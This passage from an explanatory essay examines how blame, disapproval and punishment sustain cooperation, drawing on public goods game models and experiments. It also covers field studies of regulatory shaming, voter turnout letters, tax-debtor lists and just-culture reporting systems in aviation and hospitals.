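| 90% | 36 | 18 | Cooperate |
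| 70% | 28 | 14 | Cooperate |
| 60% | 24 | 12 | Either |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Defect |
| 30% | 12 | 6 | Defect |

When more than 60 per cent of the group cooperates, blame is strong enough to keep people cooperating and to bring defectors back. Below 60 per cent, each person who stops cooperating weakens blame for everyone else, so more people stop. The same group can therefore end up with nearly everyone cooperating or nearly everyone defecting, depending on how many cooperate at the start.

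A small change in the gain from defecting can also have a large effect. When the gain is 12, cooperation will grow in a group where 65 per cent cooperate. If the gain rises to 14, the tipping point moves to 70 per cent, and cooperation in the same group collapses. If better information leads critics to make fewer mistakes, so that *p* − *q* rises to 0.6, the tipping point for a gain of 12 falls to 50 per cent.

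Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1996), in *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting*, similarly assumed that people feel the norm of living off their own work more strongly when more of the population follows it. In their model, this can produce several stable outcomes, and a gradual change in circumstances can make a society jump from one political outcome to another.

People also differ in how many others must act before they will. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots and protests, which *Modelling social norms* applies to norms more generally, this number is a person's threshold. In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot alone, the second joins because one person is rioting, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would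 riot. Cooperation can spread or stall in the same way.

There is some evidence that people punish less often when defection is more common. El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, reanalysed data on 40 people who had played a four-person public goods game with punishment. The more defectors there were in a round, the less likely players were to punish anyone. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, had about 1,000 people play prisoner's dilemmas against computer-controlled partners, 60 per cent of whom cooperated in one condition and 40 per cent in the other. Participants who had cooperated were more likely to punish a defector when most partners cooperated. But they still often punished defectors when most partners defected, and they rarely punished cooperators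 for being in the minority.

These results suggest that *B* rises less steeply with the share who cooperate than the table assumes. If *B* were 20 plus 20 times that share, and *p* − *q* were still 0.5, blame would deter defection whenever more than 20 per cent cooperated. A group could then recover from a much lower initial level of cooperation.

### How blame for one choice affects the next

Blaming a player for a past choice is a specific deterrent if she cooperates in the next round to avoid more blame, and a general deterrent if someone else cooperates because he saw her blamed.

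Suppose a newcomer thinks he is equally likely to have joined a strict group, which blames 80 per cent of defectors, or a lax one, which blames 20 per cent. He therefore puts his chance of being blamed for defecting at 50 per cent. If *B* is 20 and the group never blames cooperators, his expected loss from blame for defecting is 10, so he plans to defect.

Before he chooses, he sees the others blame a defector. A strict group is four times as likely to do this as a lax one, so he now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the group is strict. His chance of being blamed rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and his expected loss from blame rises to 13.6, so he cooperates. If he had instead seen a defector go unblamed, his expected loss would have fallen to 6.4.

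Letting a defection pass without blame can encourage others to defect. According to *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, people who see others break a rule may start to break it themselves. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* cites findings that people who break norms can look powerful to bystanders, who may then submit to them.

The newcomer learns nothing if he doesn't hear about the blame, or if he thinks it doesn't apply to him. If the others blamed the defector only because she was famous, he has little reason to expect the same treatment. If he learns that she had in fact contributed, the episode raises *q* as well as *p*.

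### Repeated play and reputation

People who meet repeatedly can deter defection without speaking. Suppose each of the four players contributes as long as everyone has contributed in every earlier round, and all of them stop for good once somebody defects. A defector gains 12 tokens in that round, getting 44 instead of 32, but loses 12 in every later round, getting 20 instead of 32. She therefore does better by cooperating if she expects more than one further round on average, which is the case when each round has a more than 50% chance of being followed by another.

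The threat to stop contributing if somebody defects fails if everybody knows which round is the last. Selfish players will defect in that round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the start. Carrying out the threat also punishes the three players who did their part, because they lose as much as the defector when the group stops contributing. If somebody defects by mistake, all four lose 12 tokens a round from then on, a loss the group avoids by blaming only the defector.

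Blame can hurt a person's reputation in ways that matter to her even if she doesn't care what others think. If a skipper known to have cheated would lose a place worth 30 tokens in next year's fishing cooperative, *B* is at least 30. Hobbes relied on this in his reply to the fool, where he argued that no alliance would knowingly keep a cheat. But reputation is only as reliable as the information people pass on, and a false rumour about an honest skipper makes honesty less worthwhile.

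### Who will do the blaming?

The deterrence condition assumes that somebody will blame defectors, but second-order free riding makes this doubtful. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, and cooperators who never punish can free ride on it.

Suppose rebuking a defector is as unpleasant for the critic as losing 2 tokens, and persuades the defector to contribute her 20 tokens in the next round. In a group of four, each of the others then gets 8 more tokens. The critic is 6 tokens better off, so speaking up is worthwhile if nobody else will, but those who keep quiet are 8 better off, so the players are in a game of chicken over who speaks. In a group of 40 sharing the same multiplied tokens, each gets only 0.8 more, so the critic ends up 1.2 tokens worse off. Nobody then has a selfish reason to rebuke the defector, even though the other members,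 apart from the defector, would gain about 30 tokens in total.

One way to keep people blaming defectors is to blame those who don't. Someone must then blame those who fail to do that, but there may be fewer failures to blame at each step. Suppose people defect in 10 of every 100 choices, and the person who ought to object keeps quiet one time in ten. That leaves one silence to criticise and, if people fail to criticise silence at the same rate, on average a tenth of a failure to do so. Being willing to act at the third step is almost no burden because the occasion rarely arises. In Henrich and Boyd's model, even a slight tendency to copy what most people do can then outweigh that burden and keep punishment going at every earlier step.

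A group can also pay for enforcement in advance, as when fishers all contribute to an inspector's wages. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that in an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, most people chose such a system if it also punished those who didn't pay for it. The group then only needs to check who has paid, which is easier than finding out who kept quiet.

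Critics can also wait until others are willing to join them. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people signal that they are willing to punish defectors, then do so together only if enough others are willing too. The burden on each punisher falls as more join in. A crew member who would never confront the captain alone might do so with six others.

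Punishment also works better when it costs the punisher little. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, participants played in successive "generations". When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high, but when it cost 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. Gossip and a cold look are usually easier to impose than a fine, and someone who avoids working with a known cheat protects himself as well as the group. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, costly punishment can't fully solve the dilemma in models where anyone may meet anyone, but strong enough punishment can in models where people deal mainly with their neighbours.

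Paying people to punish others can destabilize cooperation. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with a second player. A third player could punish the first by taking away $5 or $10. In one experiment, some of the third players got a bonus for punishing.

| | Punished players who kept everything | Punished players who shared | Difference (*p* − *q*) |
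|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid punishers | 51% | 8% | 43 points |
| Paid punishers | 72% | 23% | 49 points |

Sharing fell as soon as players learned that punishers would be paid, before anyone had punished them. By the deterrence condition, it should have risen a little, because payment slightly widened the gap between *p* and *q*. But even with a $10 penalty, a gap of 49 percentage points would have added only $4.90 to the expected cost of keeping everything, which gained a player $10. The money alone was never enough to deter a selfish player, and what players thought the punishment meant probably mattered more. Alam and Rai argue that players could no longer tell whether a paid punisher disapproved of selfishness or just wanted the bonus. A rule that only players who kept everything could be punished increased sharing, especially when punishers were paid.

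People did not foresee this. Given the choice, 42.5 per cent of players in the second role asked for a paid punisher and 24.5 per cent for an unpaid one.

### Blame can uphold almost any norm

The deterrence condition can hold even when the behaviour that blame enforces benefits no one. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that people can stabilise almost any norm, good or bad, by punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Once such punishers are common, anyone who stops complying ends up worse off, even if everyone would be better off without the norm.

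Suppose the pot in the token game returns only 0.2 tokens to each player for every token contributed. A player gains 16 tokens by keeping her 20 instead of contributing them, so she will contribute if the extra blame she expects for defecting outweighs 16 tokens. If all four players contribute for this reason, each ends up with 16 tokens instead of the 20 they could have kept.

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) ran this game with and without punishment. People contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 when they could punish each other. Mostly, high contributors punished low ones. In a second experiment, other people read the instructions and rated how appropriate each contribution was, and they were paid for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as *very*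 inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Some also saw the record of an earlier game, and those who saw more punishment tended to judge non-contributors more harshly. That comparison rests on only 30 people, and groups that punished a lot may have differed in other ways.

Boyd and Richerson's result doesn't imply that bad norms are as common as good ones. It concerns norms that people already follow and enforce, and groups with wasteful norms may lose members to groups with better norms, or copy those norms. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, however, a norm spreads because following it requires a sacrifice, whether or not the group benefits, so harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as useful ones. On either view, the fact that blame makes people follow a norm is not evidence that the norm is good.

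### Naming one person in advance

An outsider who cannot see who did what in a group can still hold every member responsible. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 how this could work. Under his approach, an outsider to the token game would penalise all four players whenever the pot held fewer than 80 tokens. If the other three contribute, a player can escape the penalty only by contributing too, so any penalty above 12 tokens deters her. But if one of the others has defected, she will be penalised whatever she does, and she gains 12 tokens by defecting as well.

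The outsider also has to be willing to penalise people who did nothing wrong. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024) model a manager who hates to withhold a bonus from someone who was not responsible for a team's failure. She promises each member a bonus if the team reaches a target, which takes work from at least two of them, and she sees only whether they reach it. Members get the chance to take charge one after another, in an order she can't see. Whoever takes charge can get the others to help, because they would feel bad about refusing a colleague who is already working.

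If the manager makes the whole team responsible, the project fails for the following reasons:

1. A member who passes up the chance to take charge doesn't make the project fail, because someone after him may still take charge. Only the last member can be responsible for the failure.
2. The manager doesn't know who was last. In a team of four, each member has at most a one in four chance of being the culprit.
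3. Suppose that each bonus is 12 and that withholding one from an innocent member would be as bad for her as losing 30. Withholding a bonus then saves her 12 at an expected cost of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, so she pays all four.
4. The members foresee this, so none of them takes charge, not even the last.

Now suppose she names one member, Ben, as responsible, and the firm's rules protect the other three from any penalty for failure. Only Ben has anything to lose, so nobody expects the others to take charge. If the project fails, the manager knows it was because Ben didn't act, and she can fairly withhold his bonus. Ben foresees this, so he takes charge and asks the others to help, and the project succeeds.

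Naming Ben works only if the others are protected from penalties. If the manager could still penalise them, any of them might have had a reason to take charge, and she would again be unable to tell whose fault the failure was. Ben differs from a scapegoat because the manager names him before the work starts. If she picked him after a failure, it would be too late for the prospect of blame to make him act.

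The model assumes that the manager is unwilling to penalise innocent people, since a manager who didn't mind doing so could use Holmström's scheme. The model also assumes that effort reliably produces success. Li and Schnedler say that naming one person can still work when luck affects the outcome, if results don't vary too much and the manager accepts that she will sometimes blame a leader who did nothing wrong.

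Above all, the person she names must be able to get the others to help. If no member can do that, the project fails no matter who is responsible. If only one member can, that member is responsible without being named. Ana might be in this position at the lake if she owned the patrol boat and only its owner could get the other fishermen to keep to a limit. The model therefore suits a work team or a small fishery much better than a country's drivers, none of whom can get the rest to stay at home.

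## What do experiments and field studies show about disapproval, shaming and punishment?

Experiments can show how much people mind blame and punishment, and whether critics target the right people. Most laboratory studies use the four-person token game and add a stage in which players can react to what each of the others contributed. Field studies have looked at companies, voters, tax debtors and governments.

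### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, each player saw what the others in the group had contributed and could give each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's income for the round. The punisher paid from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. Some players stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

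| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among players in fixed groups, 82.5 per cent contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 53 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

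A selfish player would not punish anyone in a group she is about to leave, because she would pay for it and only strangers would benefit. Players in changing groups punished free riders anyway. In both changing and fixed groups, the further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others punished her. In fixed groups, players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points, which took about two-thirds of their income for the round. The two economists found in 2002 that punishment also raised contributions when nobody met the same player twice.

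Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested more directly whether the prospect of punishment is enough to support cooperation. In one version, players found out how much they had been punished only at the end of the session, so they could not learn from it while playing. They still punished each other, and they cooperated as much as players who saw their punishment after every round.

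Punishment is wasteful at first, because both the punisher and the target lose tokens. The waste shrinks as people cooperate more and there is less to punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which groups stayed together for 50 rounds, and punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. They add that players had only one chance to punish per round and did so anonymously, which is rarely true of quarrels outside a laboratory.

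Contributions also rose with each increase in the penalty, which experimenters varied from one to four tokens lost by the target for each token spent on punishment.

### Disapproval without a fine

Fehr and Gächter's points took money from people and showed them that somebody disapproved of them. *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2003) separated the two effects. Students in the United States and France played ten rounds without points, ten with points and ten without again. In 12 groups, the points worked as fines, as in the original experiment. In another 11, the points cost nobody anything, and students were told that 10 points meant the most disapproval and 0 the least.

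Fines raised average contributions from 6.0 tokens in the first ten rounds to 11.1 in the next ten. Disapproval alone raised them from 6.6 to 9.0, a little less than half as much. Both increases probably understate the effects, since contributions usually fall over time.

For the first five rounds with points, disapproval worked as well as fines, but by the tenth, groups with fines were contributing clearly more. Their players did not end up richer, because fines use up money and disapproval is free. Groups that could only express disapproval earned more at first, and earnings in the last five rounds were similar. Contributions fell in all 23 groups after the points were removed, so neither method had created a lasting habit.

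When points carried a fine, players who received even one tended to contribute more in the next round. When points expressed only disapproval, players on average contributed more only after receiving over 15 of a possible 30, which took at least two critics because each could give no more than 10. Masclet and colleagues suggest that a person may need to see that several others agree before she changes her behaviour. They do not claim that the points caused the change, since something else associated with receiving many points might have caused it.

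Disapproval also seems to work less well among strangers. When players changed groups every round, contributions averaged 5.0 tokens with disapproval points, compared with 9.0 in fixed groups. Changing groups may itself explain part of that gap, because these players started doing so in the same round that the points were introduced. The instructions may also have exaggerated the points' effect in every group, since they stressed in bold type that the points expressed disapproval, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

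Ten rounds is too short to show whether people get used to disapproval. In a Canadian experiment, 224 students played for 40. Contributions in groups that could express disapproval rose until the seventh round and then declined. Over the last seven rounds, they were no higher than in groups with no way to react, whereas contributions in groups with fines kept rising. Players who rated each other privately, so that nobody saw the ratings, contributed more than anyone else in the early rounds. This result is hard to explain and was probably a fluke, as it appeared only in the sessions that ran first.

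People seem to learn to ignore disapproval that has no consequences. Outside the laboratory, disapproval often has consequences, because a neighbour who disapproves of someone may later refuse to help him. Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker found in 2005 that groups with both disapproval and fines cooperated more, and earned more, than groups with only one of them.

Noussair, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games*, repeated the comparison while filming the players' faces, and used software to classify their expressions. Players looked less happy when they received disapproval points, which suggests that they took in the criticism. Those with more positive expressions cooperated more and were more likely to raise their contributions in the next round. Fines produced no such consistent pattern, and Noussair and colleagues conclude that fines work simply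 by making defection less profitable. These findings are correlations, and facial expressions are an imperfect guide to feelings.

In a 2015 experiment by David Dickinson and David Masclet, players imposed smaller fines if they could first express their feelings, for example by writing a message that nobody would receive. This suggests that some punishment is a way of venting feelings, and that its deterrent effect is a by-product.

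### Retaliation

A skipper who reports his neighbour may have his own nets cut in retaliation. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added this possibility to the token game by letting players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have with no punishment at all. An earlier version of the paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose membership changed.

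A more recent experiment, reported in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), found a milder effect. In it, 336 students at the University of York played 15 rounds, either as individuals or in teams of three that made each decision together. Where punishment was possible, each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, who could then punish back on the same terms. Contributions fell over time among individuals who could not punish and mostly held up among those who could. But average contributions were not significantly higher with punishment, for individuals or for teams. Each condition had only 10 or 12 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

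Players aimed their initial punishment fairly well. Those who gave less than the group average lost 1.8 tokens a round to it, about five times as much as those who gave the average or more. Retaliation was much less selective. Players who had helped the group by punishing a low contributor lost 1.9 tokens to it, and those who had harmed the group by punishing a cooperator lost 2.6, a difference that may be due to chance.

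The teams discussed each decision in a chat window, so Kamei and Tabero could study their reasons. Teams punished more when a member suggested punishment out of anger or for pleasure, and less when they were content with what the others had given. Emotion was also associated with more retaliation. A free rider who feels attacked may therefore retaliate without considering whether he deserved the punishment.

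Talking to each other may prevent some of this damage. Andrighetto and colleagues found that groups whose members could communicate contributed and earned more than groups whose members could not, whether or not players could retaliate.

### Punishing the cooperators

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. They call punishment antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This occurred in every city, and in some, people punished cooperators as harshly as free riders.

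The table shows average contributions in the four cities with the least antisocial punishment, followed by the four with the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Students in Muscat cooperated slightly more than those in Boston when nobody could punish, but far less when everybody could. Punishment clearly raised contributions in about two-thirds of the 16 cities and made no reliable difference in the rest. How players punished cooperators varied much more between cities than how they punished free riders. Some cities did not meet the deterrence condition, because players there could not avoid punishment by contributing and so had little reason to contribute.

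A small amount of antisocial punishment can do a lot of harm. Herrmann and colleagues found that contributions were about 0.5 tokens higher for each one-point rise in a group's average punishment of free riders, but 2.2 tokens lower for each one-point rise in its antisocial punishment. The latter difference was 1.3 tokens when they compared groups within the same city.

Revenge explains some of this. Players who had been punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was probably a high contributor. Other players may have thought that high contributors were making them look bad, or may have wanted to earn more than everyone else.

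Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment works best alongside trusted courts and strong norms of cooperation, and does not replace them. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students whose countries differ in many other ways. The variation is at least a reason not to assume that a method tested in Boston or Zurich will work everywhere. Punishment can also be effective and still do no good. Abbink and colleagues found players enforcing contributions that made their whole group poorer.

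### A press release about a dangerous workplace

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has about 2,000 inspectors and can visit only a small fraction of the workplaces it regulates. In 2009 it adopted a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the fine from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

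Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. Suppose one factory is fined $39,000 and another $41,000, in a region where the cutoff is $40,000. The two have probably committed similar violations, but only the second appears in a press release. If workplaces near the second factory then improve more than workplaces near the first, the publicity is the likely reason. Comparing all publicised factories with all the rest would be misleading, because the publicised ones have worse violations and may differ in other ways. The method assumes that officials do not adjust fines to fall on one side of the cutoff, for instance to publicise a company they dislike.

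According to a summary by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches, after a press release OSHA found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. A smaller effect extended up to 50 kilometres, and fewer workers were injured or killed. The fall in injuries makes it unlikely that inspectors had merely become more lenient.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent, and that a press release about a nearby workplace has about one and a half times that effect. Since the difference at a single workplace is this small, the figure of 210 must mainly reflect the number of companies that one release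 reaches. In a region with few similar workplaces, a release would presumably replace far fewer inspections.

Johnson thinks employers improve safety because they want to avoid costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association reports that workplaces improved after a press release only where unions were strong. News of violations elsewhere may give workers an argument to use against their own employer, and a union makes that argument harder to ignore. Customers can also respond. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings maker a week after a press release about the company. Company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to a former head of OSHA.

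Shame may therefore explain little of the effect. Other employers also learn from a press release that OSHA has been in the area and hands out large fines, so some may have become more afraid of being fined. But that fear should affect employers with and without strong unions, so the difference between them suggests it is not the main explanation. The cutoff also shows the effect of publicity only for fines of around $40,000. If OSHA publicised every minor violation, newspapers might soon stop printing the releases and employers might stop worrying about them.

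### Voters and their neighbours

Most people who don't vote needn't fear how a union or customers will react. But in the United States, anyone can check public records to find out whether a particular person voted, though not for whom. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer used these records in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008). Before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006, they chose 80,000 households at random and sent each one of four letters. About 100,000 other households got no letter.

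| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Reminder, and a notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

The letter with the neighbours' records promised an updated list after the election, so recipients knew that people on their street would see whether they had voted. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. Recipients of the letter with only their own household's record also knew that somebody was keeping track, so being seen by neighbours accounts for at most 3.3 of the 8.1 points. It may account for less, since some people may have voted because they saw that others on their street did.

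Tiffany Davenport and colleagues later analyzed six experiments of this kind, covering more than a million voters, and found that the letters still raised turnout after one year and sometimes after two. In the token game, by contrast, contributions dropped as soon as the sanctions ended. One possible reason for the difference is that people find it easier to vote again once they have done it, while a player has to give up the same tokens every round. Some voters may also have expected another letter.

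In 2010, Costas Panagopoulos compared a threat to publish the names of people who failed to vote with a promise to publish the names of people who did. The threat raised turnout among both regular and occasional voters, while the promise raised it only among regular voters.

### People who owe taxes

Some American states publish the names of people with unpaid taxes. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano studied the practice in *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018). They sent letters to 34,334 people in three states who together owed about half a billion dollars. Some letters emphasised how visible the debt was to others, some the financial penalties for not paying, and some how many of the recipient's neighbours also owed tax.

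Making debts more visible led more people who owed less than $2,500 to pay, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. Reminders about financial penalties worked for both small and large debts. Information about neighbours' debts made no difference.

A person may pay $500 to get her name off a list but be unwilling or unable to pay $50,000. The longer she stays on the list, the less reputation she has left to protect. Shaming therefore worked on the people whose debts were worth least to the treasury. A government that wants most of the money back would do better to rely on financial penalties or let people pay in instalments.

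### Naming and shaming governments

Governments can often persuade their own citizens to ignore critics. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined how publicity about human rights abuses affected 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After criticism from abroad, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, and some increased them. She suggests that some governments could not control the police and soldiers responsible, while others used violence to limit the effect of the elections they had agreed to. It is hard to prove that criticism caused any of these changes, because critics tend to speak up when conditions in a country are already getting worse.

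Experiments avoid that problem but measure opinions instead of policy. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) asked Americans to consider cases in which foreign countries criticised the United States over the Paris climate agreement, which has no penalties for missing its targets. The criticism increased support for compliance. The effect was larger when the country had done part of what it promised than when it had done nothing, and larger among Democrats than Republicans. A government that had partly complied could weaken the effect by answering its critics.

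Criticism from a rival may backfire. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments condemn rivals more readily than friends, although friends are more likely to listen. Leaders can present a rival's criticism as an attack on the nation and gain support by defying it. Tingley and Tomz, however, did not find that criticism from allies was significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. The two findings may be compatible, because countries that are not allies are not necessarily rivals, and Americans may feel less threatened by foreign criticism than citizens of weaker countries do.

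### How large the effects are, and what the successes share

The studies measure different things, so we can compare their results only roughly. The table gives each change as a percentage of the starting level or of the level in the comparison group.

| Study | What people or firms faced | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, fixed groups | Fines from other players | Contributions 127% higher |
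| Masclet and colleagues | Fines from other players | Contributions 85% higher |
| Masclet and colleagues | Disapproval from other players | Contributions 37% higher |
| Gerber and colleagues | Neighbours seeing their voting record | Turnout 27% higher |
| Johnson | News about a similar firm nearby | Violations 73% lower |

Fines had a larger effect than disapproval wherever researchers compared the two over more than a few rounds. Disapproval alone had a moderate effect, which lasted longest for easy, infrequent actions such as voting.

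Johnson's result is mainly about general deterrence, because the firms he studied improved after a newspaper named another firm. The campaign against tax debtors relied on specific deterrence, targeting people already on the list, and it worked only on small debts. Critics of governments mostly hope to change the government they name, and their record is mixed. People who have already been shamed may be angry, be unable to comply or no longer care, while onlookers can still protect their reputations by behaving well. Criticism that doesn't change its target may therefore still influence other people, though the critic can only find out by looking at what they do.

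Johnson's 73 per cent describes how companies responded to shaming, which isn't a measure of what shame does to a person. A company has no feelings to hurt, and its managers responded where workers could make trouble for them. Voters responded even though the only consequence was that their neighbours would know. Shaming a firm therefore depends on someone having power over it, while shaming a person can work through embarrassment alone. People can also be hurt in ways that firms can't, so shaming them needs a stronger justification.

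In the successful cases, the information was accurate and it was clear exactly what people had to do. Electoral rolls record who voted, and OSHA publicised a fine only after an inspection. The people who changed were also able to do what was asked, whether that meant spending an hour at a polling station, paying a small debt or fitting a guard rail to a machine. They also cared about the audience or had reason to fear it. Criticism from a rival government can fail because the audience at home may take the target's side.

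Only some everyday collective action problems meet these conditions. Keeping a shared bin store clean is one that does, because neighbours can see who leaves rubbish on the floor, and picking it up takes a minute. Sunday driving doesn't meet them, because nobody keeps a public record of the drives, drivers disagree about whether one drive is wrong, and some people need the car more than their neighbours realise. Sending a street a list of everyone's mileage would probably start arguments and prevent few journeys.

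## When does blaming individuals make things worse, and what can replace it?

If a list of everyone's mileage started arguments on a street, the neighbours could throw it away and make peace, but other effects of blame are harder to undo. Blame can provoke retaliation, which ruined cooperation in some token games. It can also lead people to hide their mistakes, distract them from bad rules, or expose one person to more criticism than anybody intended. If a group replaces blame with a fine, people may treat the fine as the price of doing wrong.

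### Hidden mistakes

Players in the token game can see what everyone contributed, but a pilot who almost turns onto the wrong runway may be the only person who knows about it. If he reports it, the airport can repaint its markings before another crew makes the same mistake, but he may get the blame. Reporting a near miss is therefore also a collective action problem, because the pilot takes the risk and everybody who flies benefits.

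Suppose being blamed for the mistake would be as bad for him as losing 30 tokens, and there is a 10 per cent chance that others will find out if he keeps quiet. He then loses the equivalent of 30 tokens if he reports it, and 3 on average if he keeps quiet. If people who hide mistakes get three times as much blame, he still loses only 9 on average by keeping quiet. Making all blame harsher doesn't help, because it adds more to what he loses by reporting than to what he loses by keeping quiet.

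Danish pilots seem to have reasoned like this. According to a 2007 presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration, a freedom of information law forced it in 1997 to reveal the contents of the reports it received. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. A new law in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that flight reports then rose by more than 75 per cent. Many of the new reports described a risk that planes or vehicles would stray onto a runway in use, and the authorities acted to prevent it.

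Since the law also made it illegal *not* to report, we can't tell how much of the rise came from removing the threat of punishment. A Dutch case gives a better idea of the threat's effect. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake because a tug was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon wrote in *Flight International* that controllers' reports still fell by half. People can't fix faults they don't hear about, but these figures count reports, not accidents, so they don't prove that blame made flying more dangerous.

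Hospitals have a similar problem on a larger scale. *No Blame No Gain?* (Parker and Davies, 2020) cites a review which found that care itself harmed patients in just under 10 per cent of hospital admissions, and that almost half of these cases were avoidable. Parker and Davies add that giving a patient one dose of a drug can take 80 to 200 steps, so a mistake rarely has a single cause. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on hospital nurses, found that many feared being disciplined, demoted or fired if they reported an error.

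There is less evidence that removing blame from hospitals works. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital to respond to errors less punitively. Afterwards, the nurses under them said that they were less inclined to stay silent and that they reported errors more often. But the study had no comparison group, and the hospital was working to meet national patient safety standards anyway.

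### Just culture

Most safety experts prefer a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness, because a rule against blaming anyone would also protect a surgeon who operates drunk. In 2014 the European Union wrote this into its aviation law. Staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" are not tolerated.

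Hospitals often add a category between honest error and recklessness. If a nurse confuses two similar labels, she has made an error, and her managers should comfort her and change the labels. If she skips a check because everyone on the ward skips it, she and her colleagues need coaching. Only someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk deserves a penalty. To tell these cases apart, managers can ask whether another person with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. This resembles the plea that someone else would have done it anyway, but managers are asking whether the nurse was more careless than her colleagues, not whether her mistake made a difference.

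The line is hard to draw in practice. When the European Commission reviewed the aviation law after five years, it found more and better reports, but also difficulties in applying the rules on just culture. Before people report, they have to guess how others will classify what they did. If the pilot in the earlier example thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his managers will call his mistake reckless, he loses 6 tokens on average by reporting it. That is more than the 3 he loses by staying silent, but less than the 9 he would lose if concealment brought three times as much blame. A just culture therefore works best when people are blamed more for hiding a mistake than for making one.

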